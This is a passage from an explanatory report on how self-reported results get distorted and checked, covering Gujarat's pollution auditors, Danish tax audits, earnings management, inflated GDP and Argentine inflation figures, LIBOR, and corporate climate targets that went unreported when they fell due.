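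When manipulators were present, managers did worse than if they had ignored the market. Many voted against the highest price, as if reversing the deception would reveal the truth. When everyone knew about the manipulators, 30% of votes went this way. Their distrust was sometimes reasonable, because in five of the fourteen sessions, ignoring prices in the manipulated rounds would have paid better than following them. Managers followed prices most often in the four sessions where prices in those rounds were always right, which suggests they could partly tell good markets from bad.

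With only seven sessions on each side, some of these differences are uncertain. In clean rounds, suspicion raised the share of votes for the status quo from 2% to 13%, a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). It also cut the share of rounds in which the managers adopted the right policy from 93% to 76%, but this change was just short of significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.065).

If readers of company reports behave like these managers, the possibility of cheating also hurts honest companies. A manufacturer that halves its accidents and reports this accurately may get little credit from customers who know that it keeps the only log.

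### Income that somebody else also reports

A tax return is a self-report that affects how much tax a person owes. In Denmark, employers report wages directly to the tax authority and banks report interest. For other income, such as the profits of a small business, the authority mostly depends on what the taxpayer declares.

In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the other half. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. It told some of them that an audit was certain and others that the chance was one in two.

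*Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, covers a sample of 42,784 people. Their evasion rate was 0.2% to 0.9% for the categories of income that third parties also reported, and around 40% for income that only the taxpayer reported.

Most Danish income is reported by someone other than the taxpayer, so the overall rate of evasion is low. For example, if someone with 200,000 kroner in wages and 10,000 from a side business hides 0.3% of the wages and 40% of the side income, the total hidden is 4,600 kroner, or 2.2% of everything earned. Kleven and colleagues conclude that Danes mostly lack the opportunity to cheat, though the overall rate alone could be mistaken for a sign of unusual honesty.

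People were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of income, however. They choose whether to run a business, and those who want to evade tax may choose work that leaves no records. Auditors also miss some cash payments, so the true gap could be larger. The evidence on the effect of audits is stronger because audits were randomly assigned. Both past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income. Neither affected how much they declared of the income that third parties reported, where there was little evasion to correct.

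An employer's report works as a check because the employer usually gains nothing by understating a worker's wages. The check fails if the employer and worker agree to report a lower wage, pay the rest in cash and split the tax they save. The same risk arises when a company hires its own auditor.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. The scheme has safeguards on paper: the regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no audit firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that files false reports can lose its certificate.

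Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, noticed that audits were suspiciously cheap. An auditor had to send a team to the plant three times a year, take samples and pay a laboratory to analyse them. The researchers estimated that this cost about 40,000 rupees (800 US dollars) for a textile plant, the most common kind in their study. Plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, and people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Many auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements.

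Honest auditors struggled to compete at these prices. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues mention in a 2012 draft of the same paper that many of the auditors with the best reputations had scaled back or closed their audit businesses to focus on consulting.

#### What the experiment changed

The researchers and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, ran a two-year experiment starting in 2009. It covered all 473 plants of the relevant class in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 240 plants to stay under the old rules as a control group and 233 to move to new ones.

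Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then did *back-checks*, repeating a random 20% of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. Auditors knew that back-checks might happen but not where or when.

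In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at control plants. The auditors there did not expect them, and the results did not affect their pay. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both sets of rules.

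#### What the auditors reported

The table gives approximate figures from their estimates for eight pollutants. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Old rules: auditors | Old rules: back-checks | New rules: auditors | New rules: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Readings just below the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
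| Just below the limit, particulates only | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported 85% of readings as compliant, but the back-checks found that only 56% were. Auditors therefore falsely reported 29 in every 100 readings as compliant, about a third of those they passed. The new rules cut the gap between the auditors' reports and the back-checks to about 5 percentage points.

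These figures also give a real-world estimate of $a$, the chance that a failure appears in the report as a success. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a breach, they passed about 65% of breaches as compliant under the old rules (29 of the 44 in every hundred readings) and about 14% under the new rules.

The pattern is clearest for particulates, the fine dust from factory boilers. Auditors reported nearly three-quarters of control plants in the narrow band just below the limit and only 7% above it, while the back-checks found 59% above it.

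Readings can cluster below a legal limit without anyone lying, because factories might clean up just enough to comply, or officials might have set the limit at a level most factories already met. But the back-checks would then show the same cluster, and they didn't. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for auditors to write down a safe-looking number than to measure, even when the true number would have been lower.

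Another possibility is that factories cheated the auditors. They knew the date of each audit in advance and could switch on their filters for the day, whereas the back-checks were unannounced. This could explain some of the gap, but factories under the new rules also knew their audit dates, and for them the gap almost disappeared.

The same audit firms reported differently under the new rules, so the change was not simply due to more honest auditors joining the scheme. Nine firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. A stricter version of this test, which also subtracts the back-check reading, gave a result in the same direction but with less certainty (p = 0.12).

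#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. At plants whose waste water received no further treatment, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre in biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen waste water removes from a river. The legal limit is 30 milligrams per litre.

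The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings are genuine, because the same plants had a history of violations and other high readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

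The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which polluted less but still exceeded the limit. These plants faced the greatest risk of punishment if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

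Suppose a forecasting platform had asked whether the reform would reduce pollution, and had used the auditors' reports to settle the question. Auditors reported 15 percentage points fewer compliant readings under the new rules than under the old, so the answer would have been "no" even though pollution fell. When measurement improves, the new figures can't be compared with the old ones, and an honest subject can look worse than a dishonest one.

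The new rules also did not address plants that filed no audit, which made up roughly 30% of both groups in any given year. Some had closed or disputed that the requirement applied to them, and others risked a penalty. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty control plants were among those that did not file.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The new scheme introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks together, and added the bonus for accuracy a year later. Any one of these changes might have caused most of the effect, or they might have worked only together. Testing every combination of the four changes would have required sixteen groups with about 30 plants in each, too few plants per group to detect anything but very large effects.

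The parts probably depend on each other. If auditors had received higher fees without back-checks, they could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. Back-checks alone would have left auditors competing for customers who wanted lenient reports. With random assignment alone, a factory could still have bribed its auditor, and a low fee would not have paid for the laboratory work.

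The timing of the bonus gives some separate evidence. Reported pollution at plants in the new scheme had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Nothing similar happened in the control group. It's hard to see why factories would suddenly have become dirtier then, so the bonus probably made auditors more accurate. But the bonus's start date wasn't randomized, so something else could have changed at the same time.

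The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Near the end of the experiment, when the colleges began checking control plants too, audit firms that had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at other control plants, possibly because they realised that checks could now happen there. The study offers no comparable way to isolate the effects of random assignment or central payment, the two changes that most directly ended the auditor's dependence on the factory.

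Gujarat's regulator decided in January 2015 to assign environmental auditors at random and have their work double-checked, according to the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which supported the study. The experiment is much stronger evidence for the full package than for those two measures alone. It lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually begin colluding with auditors.

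By tentative estimates, the reform costs 1,300 dollars per plant and brings benefits worth 7,300 dollars, mostly from cleaner air and water. The benefit figure is less certain because it relies on estimates of the harm from pollution that may not apply in Gujarat.

### From small factories to large companies

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that auditors' terms of work affect their honesty. The same firms, using the same equipment, reported differently when their appointment, pay and supervision changed. The Danish results suggest that the conditions of reporting also affect honesty when people report on themselves. Neither experiment involved a large company making a single important claim, as is usual with a corporate pledge or a forecast about a new product.

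Company size alone probably doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared the credit ratings two agencies gave the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. The study was not a randomized experiment, but it concerns larger firms and a more developed market.

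Duflo and colleagues expect a market with a few large auditors to produce better audits than one with many small ones, because large auditors have more reputation to lose. Even in Gujarat, they found some sign that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also point out that in the United States, where a few firms dominate, reputation without regulatory oversight has not reliably kept reporting honest.

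One-off claims are a more serious obstacle. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest back-checker will sometimes disagree. Duflo and colleagues could detect dishonesty because they had hundreds of matched readings and the errors were heavily skewed in one direction. If a manufacturer claims once that its new press is safe, there is only one result to compare. A disagreement might mean that somebody lied or that the two testers used different methods, and nobody can calculate an accuracy bonus from a single case.

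The second measurement also requires that whatever was tested is still available. A factory's chimney is still there ten days after an audit, but a company may have changed or discarded a prototype or an early version of an AI model. In such cases, somebody has to arrange the back-check before the first test, and the company has to agree to preserve what it is testing.

Random assignment is harder too. Gujarat had dozens of firms that could measure the same pollutants in visits of about a day. An auditor of a multinational's accounts may need months to learn how the business works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods in such cases, but that gives the two sides more time to become dependent on each other. Only a few people may be able to check a highly specialised claim, and some of them may hope to work for the company later.

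The Danish approach avoids some of these problems because it uses records that somebody else already keeps. A manufacturer's insurer and the local hospital, for example, would both know about serious injuries at its plants. This works even for a one-off claim, as long as the record keeper has no stake in the answer and is free to share the records. It doesn't help with facts that nobody outside the company records.

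Better evidence also needs to carry consequences if it is to change behavior. The dirtiest factories in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator could shut off their electricity, while those slightly over the limit faced little risk of punishment and barely changed. A large company that breaks a voluntary pledge often faces no formal penalty. An honest audit would still let forecasters settle the question correctly, but the company might have little reason to behave differently.

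## Company accounts and official statistics compared with outside measurements

### Two ways to detect a distorted report

The auditors in Gujarat were caught because their readings bunched just below the legal limit and disagreed with a separate set of measurements. Researchers have looked for the same two signs in company accounts and national statistics, where nobody can send engineers to repeat the work.

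Looking for bunching requires only the reports themselves. A company's profit depends on thousands of sales, bills and delays, so across several thousand companies the numbers should not change abruptly at exactly zero. To check, researchers sort companies into narrow bands of profit and count them. If $N_{-1}$ companies are in the band of smallest losses, and $N_{-2}$ and $N_{1}$ are in the bands on either side, a common test statistic is

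$$\frac{N_{-1}-\frac{1}{2}(N_{-2}+N_{1})}{s},$$

where $s$ is the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce. With 200 companies in the band below and 260 in the band above, one would expect about 230 in between. If there are only 120, nearly half the expected small losses are missing. The test needs a known threshold and a great many reports, and it can't identify which companies moved.

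Researchers can instead compare a company's or government's report with data it doesn't produce, such as shop prices collected by outsiders or light recorded by satellites. These data seldom measure exactly the same thing as the report, so researchers have to learn how the two are normally related, usually by studying companies or governments with less reason or less freedom to exaggerate.

### Profits that just reach the target

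Stock analysts forecast a company's quarterly earnings per share, and investors treat the average forecast as a target. The company's managers prepare the accounts that show whether the company met it.

In *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) found unusually few small losses and small declines in earnings, and unusually many small profits and small increases. In *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds*, Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser (1999) studied quarterly results from 5,387 companies between 1974 and 1996. The number of companies jumped at three points: a profit of one cent per share, earnings equal to those of the same quarter a year earlier, and the analysts' average forecast. The forecast mattered least, because the jump there appeared only among companies that had also made a profit and matched the previous year's earnings.

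Their model explains why few companies report earnings just below a threshold and many report earnings at or just above it. An executive earns a bonus worth 10 units for reaching the target, and can borrow $M$ units of earnings from next year, which reduces next year's earnings by $e^M-1$. Borrowing one unit costs 1.7, two costs 6.4 and three costs 19.1, so an executive will borrow to cover a shortfall of one or two units but not three. Executives who are far short of the target may make this year look worse so that next year's target is easier to reach.

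If companies borrow from future earnings to reach a threshold, they should do worse afterwards. To test this, Degeorge and colleagues grouped companies by the change in their annual earnings per share from the previous year.

| Change in earnings per share | Number of results | Median change the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by 1 to 5 cents | 1,143 | +13 cents |
| Rose by 0 to 4 cents | 2,220 | +8 cents |
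| Rose by 5 to 9 cents | 3,688 | +9 cents |
| Rose by 10 to 14 cents | 4,049 | +12 cents |

Companies that had just missed the previous year's figure later improved more than those that had just reached it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). Degeorge and colleagues found almost no tendency for bad years to precede good ones among companies far from the threshold, so such a tendency probably does not explain the difference.

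When a company steers its results towards a forecast, it also makes the forecaster look more accurate. Suppose analysts expect earnings of 190 cents per share, and the company would otherwise report 187, but its managers raise the reported figure to 190. The analysts' error falls from three cents to zero, although they have learned nothing about the business.

Managers influence analysts' forecasts as well as reported results, so a company that beats expectations may have lowered them first. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed about 400 finance executives and interviewed 20 more. About 81% of survey respondents gave analysts at least some guidance. Most of the interviewees said they guided analysts to a number below the company's internal target, to improve the odds of a positive surprise.

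### False accounting and real changes

Near the end of a quarter, a company that is three cents a share short of forecast earnings can close the gap in several ways. It can record a fake sale, which is fraud. It can assume that fewer customers will default on their debts, which accounting rules may allow. Or it can delay repairing a machine until the next quarter. An honest recount would expose the fake sale and might change the estimate of defaults, but it would confirm the profit from delaying the repair, because the company really did spend less. The delayed repair is therefore outcome manipulation. The forecast settles correctly, but the reported profit is a weaker guide to the health of the business than investors think.

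Degeorge and colleagues did not try to separate false or flexible accounting from real changes, because both produce the same cluster. Graham and colleagues asked executives directly, using a questionnaire that described a company about to miss its earnings target and excluded fraud as an answer.

| What the company might do | Executives who agreed |
|---|---|
| Cut spending on research, advertising, maintenance and the like | 80% |
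| Delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value | 55% |
| Book revenue this quarter if either quarter is justifiable | 40% |
| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | 28% |
| Change accounting assumptions, such as those for pensions | 8% |

Another question described a project that would return 16% a year at a company whose cost of capital was 12%. Executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average if the company would still hit the analysts' forecast exactly, but at 59% if the project would make it miss by ten cents a share.

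Only about one in ten of the executives approached had answered, soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. They may have found it easier to admit to delaying repairs than to manipulating the accounts. But the preference may be real. One interviewee said that auditors can challenge an accounting choice but can't readily challenge an ordinary business decision. If so, stricter audits may lead managers to change business decisions instead of manipulating the accounts.

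In *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, Roychowdhury found abnormal business activity among companies reporting small annual profits. A company can raise its reported profit by making more goods than it sells. For example, if a factory has fixed costs of 1 million dollars and makes and sells 100,000 units, each unit carries 10 dollars of those costs. If it makes 125,000 units and still sells 100,000, each carries 8 dollars, so the cost charged against this year's sales falls by 200,000 dollars. That amount is recorded in the value of the unsold inventory instead. A company might also overproduce because it expects strong demand, but Roychowdhury's checks favored the wish to avoid a loss over innocent responses to business conditions.

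### Does the clustering prove manipulation?

Small losses can also be rare for reasons other than manipulation. Tax moves profitable companies' results towards zero, while one-off charges move loss-making companies' results further below it. Borrowing costs may also contribute. *Evidence that financing decisions contribute to the zero-earnings discontinuity* reports a break at zero in the distribution of earnings before tax, but none in that of earnings before interest.

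More subtly, rounding can create a false spike at zero. Companies report earnings per share in whole cents, and researchers often divide by the share price to compare companies. One cent then becomes a different fraction for each company, but zero remains zero, so results pile up there. Degeorge and colleagues avoided this by counting the original cents. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) answered critics who blamed the clustering on scaling and on the choice of companies. They argued that the critics' methods had erased the break at zero, and that other methods restored it in the same data.

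The Sarbanes-Oxley Act seemed to offer a better test. The United States passed it in 2002, after Enron collapsed, to tighten the oversight of auditors and make executives certify their accounts. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that the break at zero earnings vanished soon afterwards and did not return. It should have survived if taxes or rounding had produced it.

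Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier (2022), in *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity*, agree that the break shrank but doubt that the Act was the cause. Before 1995, about half the expected number of very small losses were missing. During the dotcom boom, companies with almost no sales listed at enormous valuations. Their losses were tiny relative to their market value, so they added to the number of small losses without any change in how other companies behaved. When Chardonnens and colleagues excluded companies with sales below 2 million dollars, the decline became gradual, and the break reappeared in some later years. They suggest that the New York Stock Exchange contributed to the decline by relaxing its rules on loss-making companies from 1995. That would still mean managers had been responding to incentives, but to the exchange's rules rather than the Act.

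US companies need not have their quarterly accounts audited. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) found that the break persisted in quarterly results after the Act and had shrunk less than in annual results. This fits the view that auditors restrain managers, though quarterly accounts also rely more on estimates.

Managed earnings are still the most likely explanation for much of the clustering, because innocent causes don't easily explain both the jumps at several different targets and the weaker results that follow. But nobody can work out from the number of missing losses how many companies were dishonest, because a company that earned one cent by luck looks the same as one that postponed its repairs or invented a sale.

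### Economic growth seen from space

Governments publish the growth figures that voters, lenders and aid donors use to judge them. Economists can't remeasure a whole economy, but satellites record how much light each country gives off at night, and that light tends to increase as people build, manufacture and consume more.

*Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) uses satellite data on night lights to improve growth estimates for countries with poor statistics. It combines official growth with the growth predicted from lights, giving the two roughly equal weight where national accounts are weak. If such a country reports 6% growth and the lights data imply 4%, the best estimate is about 5%. This method assumes that errors in official figures are accidental and may go in either direction.

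Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, asked whether the errors favor the government. Suppose a 10% increase in light normally goes with 3% growth in official GDP in democracies, but 4.05% in autocracies. Autocracies are then reporting 35% more growth for the same change in light. Martinez estimated that they overstate growth by about this proportion, so true growth of 4% would be reported as 5.4%. Over 20 years at those rates, the economy would become 2.2 times as large, but official figures would show it as 2.9 times as large.

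Lights may have a different relationship with output in autocracies. An economy that grows by expanding well-lit cities will brighten more than one that grows by pumping oil, even if both report honestly. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2018, an early draft) tested this objection by allowing for differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and the capacity of statistical offices, and found that none of them explained the gap.

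The timing of the gap is harder to explain innocently. The gap was wider in years of low growth and before elections, when a government has more reason to exaggerate. It also widened after countries became ineligible for foreign aid reserved for poor countries, when their governments no longer risked losing that aid by looking too successful.

The gap also depended on what outsiders could check. In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez said that autocracies avoid inflating figures that other parties can validate, such as international trade. The exaggeration was concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which have no such outside check. This resembles the Danish tax results, in which people evaded little tax on income that someone else also reported.

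These findings support deliberate exaggeration as a general pattern, but they don't prove that any particular country exaggerated. Satellite measurements contain errors, and a new lighting programme or an unusual industry can make one country's lights misleading. The estimate also measures exaggeration relative to democracies, so it misses any exaggeration common to both kinds of government. The lights also can't show who changed a figure, or why. A minister may have ordered the change, or a local official may have been afraid to report a bad year. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* cites an extreme example of what officials had to fear, in which the Soviet Union executed those in charge of its 1937 census because of the results.

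### Argentina's debts and its own statistics

Argentina's official inflation figures affected both the government's reputation and what it owed, because some of its peso bonds were indexed to inflation as measured by the national statistics office, INDEC. In early 2007 the government replaced the official who ran the price index, and reported inflation soon fell well below private economists' estimates.

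In a 2013 study, *Online and official price indexes*, Alberto Cavallo compared official price indexes in five Latin American countries with prices on the website of each country's largest supermarket between October 2007 and March 2011. Online inflation roughly matched the official rate in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. In Argentina it averaged about 20% a year, while the official rate was about 8%. At those rates, a 1,000-peso bond linked to inflation would grow to 1,260 pesos after three years on the official index, but to 1,728 on the online one.

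A single supermarket's prices can't represent everything a household buys, since they omit rent, school fees and bus fares. The comparison with the other four countries makes it much less likely that a fault in the online measure caused the Argentine gap, because the same fault should have appeared there too. In 2011 the Argentine government also tried to discourage outside measurement by fining private consultancies that published higher inflation estimates, but it had no such power over a researcher in the United States who was downloading prices from the web.

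Argentina had also attached GDP-linked securities to the bonds it offered in 2005 and 2010 to creditors holding its defaulted bonds. These securities paid for a given year only if real GDP exceeded a set level and grew faster than a set rate, and if total payments were still below a cap. INDEC's figures determined whether the first two conditions were met.

These securities gave the government an incentive that partly conflicted with the one from its inflation-linked bonds. Real growth is the growth in the value of output after subtracting price rises, so a country that understates inflation and uses the same price figures to calculate real GDP overstates growth. By understating inflation, Argentina could therefore save money on its inflation-linked bonds but owe more on these securities.

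The London court case concerned 2013, when growth had to reach about 3.2% for the securities to pay out. A preliminary official indicator had put growth at 4.9%. In March 2014 INDEC changed the base year of its GDP series from 1993 to 2004. The new series showed growth of about 3.0%, and Argentina paid nothing.

Changing a base year is ordinary statistical practice, because old prices gradually stop reflecting what an economy produces. The contract anticipated it and included a formula for converting the target. Rough arithmetic shows how much depended on that formula. If the old series showed 4.9% growth and the new one 3.0%, converting each year's target separately would lower the required growth to

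$$1.032\times\frac{1.030}{1.049}-1\approx 1.3\%.$$

Growth of 3.0% easily passes that test, but it fails if the required rate stays at 3.2%.

Several investment funds sued, and in April 2023 the High Court in London held in *Palladian Partners v Argentina* that Argentina had misapplied the conversion and owed about 1.3 billion euros on the securities issued in that currency. The dispute was about how to read the contract, so the funds did not have to prove that anybody had falsified GDP. They won because the contract specified in advance how to treat a new statistical series. If payment had depended only on the growth rate INDEC announced, the same change of base year could have defeated their claim.

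### The banks that set LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was based on answers to a hypothetical question, whereas Argentina's statistics measured something that had happened. Each working day, every bank on a panel of large banks stated the interest rate at which it thought it could borrow from other banks. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the answers and averaged the rest. Loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars, including contracts held by the panel banks, were tied to this average.

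Averaging limited how much one bank could change the result, but small changes were worth a lot of money. Suppose that 16 banks answer and the administrator averages the middle eight. One bank's honest answer of 3.00% would have been among those eight, but it submits a very low figure instead. The administrator discards that figure and includes another bank's 2.96%, so the average falls by 0.005 percentage points. On a three-month contract covering 10 billion dollars, that moves about 125,000 dollars from one side to the other.

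In June 2012 Barclays settled with British and American regulators, who had found that its traders asked the staff submitting rates to adjust them to help the traders' positions. During the financial crisis the bank had also submitted low rates to avoid looking as though it had trouble borrowing. The regulators could establish these motives because they had the staff's messages, whereas from the rates alone they could have learned only that the submissions were too low.

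Outsiders had become suspicious by 2008, when the borrowing rates banks submitted for LIBOR looked low compared with the cost of insuring the banks' debts against default. But that insurance measures a different risk, and its price can rise for unrelated reasons. The rate on actual loans between banks would have been a better check, but banks made few such loans during the crisis, particularly for longer periods. The main replacement for LIBOR in dollar contracts is calculated from actual overnight loans. A company's emissions total or an AI developer's benchmark score is similarly hard to check when nobody else has measured it.

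## What happened to corporate climate targets when they fell due

Companies calculate their own emissions, mostly from fuel bills, electricity meters and standard conversion factors. They also choose their own climate targets and report whether they met them. Many of these targets ended in 2020, so researchers could study a large set of corporate promises with the same deadline. Emissions are also measured in a common unit, tonnes of carbon dioxide, while AI companies' safety pledges have no common unit.

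*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracks 1,041 companies with targets for 2020. These companies directly emitted about 2.5 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases that year, roughly 5% of the world total.

### How the researchers classified the targets

The data came from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which sends companies a yearly questionnaire about their emissions. CDP asks whether the company had an active emissions target and, if so, how large it was, when it ended and how much of it the company had completed. Companies can decline to answer.

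Reporting standards divide emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what a company emits directly, such as from its boilers and trucks. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity and heat it buys, and Scope 3 covers everything else in its value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of its products. Jiang and colleagues kept only targets for Scope 1 or 2, over which companies have more control. Each target also had to cover more than 80% of the company's emissions in that scope and run for more than three years from its base year. On average, the targets called for cutting emissions by about 24%.

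The researchers counted a target as achieved if the company's latest report on it gave its status as "achieved" or its progress as 100%. They counted an incomplete target as failed if the company still reported on it in 2021, when CDP collected figures for 2020, and as disappeared if the company had stopped reporting on it before 2021. They left out companies that had stopped answering CDP altogether, so the companies with disappeared targets were still filling in the questionnaire.

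| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

About 9% of companies had more than one target of the same type and scope, and the researchers kept only the broadest. A company with several targets of different kinds counted as failed if any of them failed, but a company with one achieved target and one that had disappeared counted as achieved. The table therefore understates how many companies let a target disappear.

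### Counting the silent companies

Of the 1,041 companies, 721 disclosed an outcome and 320 did not. The success rate is 88% if the companies that did not disclose are excluded, and 61% if they are counted as failures.

Jiang and colleagues could check some of the silent companies because they had kept publishing their emissions. Suppose a manufacturer emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2010 and promised a 20% cut by 2020. If it reports 88,000 tonnes for 2020 and no longer mentions the target, anyone who kept the old report can see that it missed. The researchers made this comparison for companies with absolute targets, which limit total emissions, but lacked the output figures to do it for intensity targets, which limit emissions per unit of output or sales. Of the companies they could check, 63.2% would have missed their targets.

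If the same proportion applied to all 320, about 202 would have missed, raising total failures from 88 to about 290. This is only an illustration, since companies with intensity targets may have done better or worse.

Suppose a forecasting platform had asked whether each company would meet its 2020 target, and a forecaster had answered 88% every time. The forecaster's Brier score (lower is better) would depend mostly on how the platform resolved questions about companies that didn't report whether they had met their targets.

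| Treatment of the 320 silent companies | Success rate | Forecaster's average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel their questions | 88% | 0.11 |
| Assume that 63.2% of them missed | 72% | 0.23 |
| Count them all as failures | 61% | 0.31 |

Cancelling every question whose answer nobody published would have removed mostly failures here and distorted comparisons between industries. Of the 28 energy companies, 15 achieved their targets, two failed and 11 disclosed no outcome. Among companies that disclosed an outcome, 88% of energy companies succeeded, compared with 78% of materials companies (makers of steel, cement, chemicals and the like). When the companies that disclosed no outcome are included, the known success rates are nearly the same, at 54% for energy and 51% for materials.

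In Dye's model of disclosure, silence protects a company because its audience can't tell whether it has a result. These companies had published their 2020 emissions, so anyone could tell that they had results. A missed target could stay hidden only because few people compared those emissions with the old target.

### Why a target might disappear

Some companies may have dropped targets they expected to miss. Companies whose targets disappeared had been behind schedule in earlier years more often than companies that achieved theirs. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% of the companies that dropped their targets did so in 2020.

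Others seem to have replaced a 2020 target with a stricter one that had a later deadline. Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference in emissions cuts between companies with disappeared targets and companies that achieved theirs, which suggests that some of the companies that went silent were doing well. A company that replaces a target of a 10% cut by 2020 with one of a 50% cut by 2030 may see no reason to keep reporting on the old target.

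A stricter new target can still hide a missed one. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that the airline Finnair's 2020 target was absent from its financial statements when 2020 arrived. By then Finnair had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero (removing or offsetting as much greenhouse gas as it emits) by 2045. The new targets were ambitious, but they did not show whether Finnair had met the old one.

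The American electricity company Xcel Energy also followed missed targets with a more ambitious one. It promised to cut its emissions per unit of output by 7% between 2004 and 2012, and then to cut its total emissions to 23% below their 2005 level by 2017. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) checked both promises against emissions data for each of the company's generating units and found that Xcel had missed both. In 2018 Xcel promised an 80% cut by 2030. Researchers could check whether it met the earlier targets because US law requires large power plants to report each generating unit's emissions. Most companies' emissions are not publicly recorded in this much detail.

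### How firm is an "achieved" target?

The 633 successes are also based on the companies' own figures. Jiang and colleagues tested their categories by comparing emissions cuts, and found that companies with failed targets had cut less than those with achieved ones. But the data on cuts also came from the companies' answers to CDP. The test shows that the answers were broadly consistent with each other, but they would also be consistent if a company had exaggerated both its cuts and its success in meeting targets.

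The definition is also generous because it counted a 2020 target as achieved if a company reported reaching it in 2017 and then stopped reporting on it, even if emissions later rose again. The pandemic may also have helped some companies meet their targets by reducing travel and production in the final year.

Accounting choices can change a company's reported emissions even when it reports honestly. IIASA's *The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026) cites research showing that flexible accounting alone can change them by about a factor of two. For example, a company might use 10,000 megawatt-hours of electricity from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Under the "location-based" method, it reports 4,000 tonnes. If it buys renewable energy certificates for all of that electricity, it can report zero under the "market-based" method,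 although the power reaching its offices is the same.

Several large companies, including NVIDIA and T-Mobile, reported zero market-based emissions from electricity in 2025 despite substantial location-based emissions, according to an analysis by the business research group The Conference Board in *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026). The market-based figure credits companies for renewable energy certificates, which may support new wind and solar farms, so it isn't meaningless. But a question about whether a company "halved its electricity emissions" could settle either way unless it specifies which figure to use.

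A company's emissions total can also fall because it sold a factory, which will go on polluting under its new owner, or because the local electricity supply became cleaner. Aldy and colleagues stress that it is hard to separate such changes, and the effects of government policy, from what a company did because of its target. An outsider who recounted the emissions would confirm the reported fall in each case, and the target would be correctly settled as achieved even though it might have had no effect.

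### Rewards for announcing, few penalties for missing

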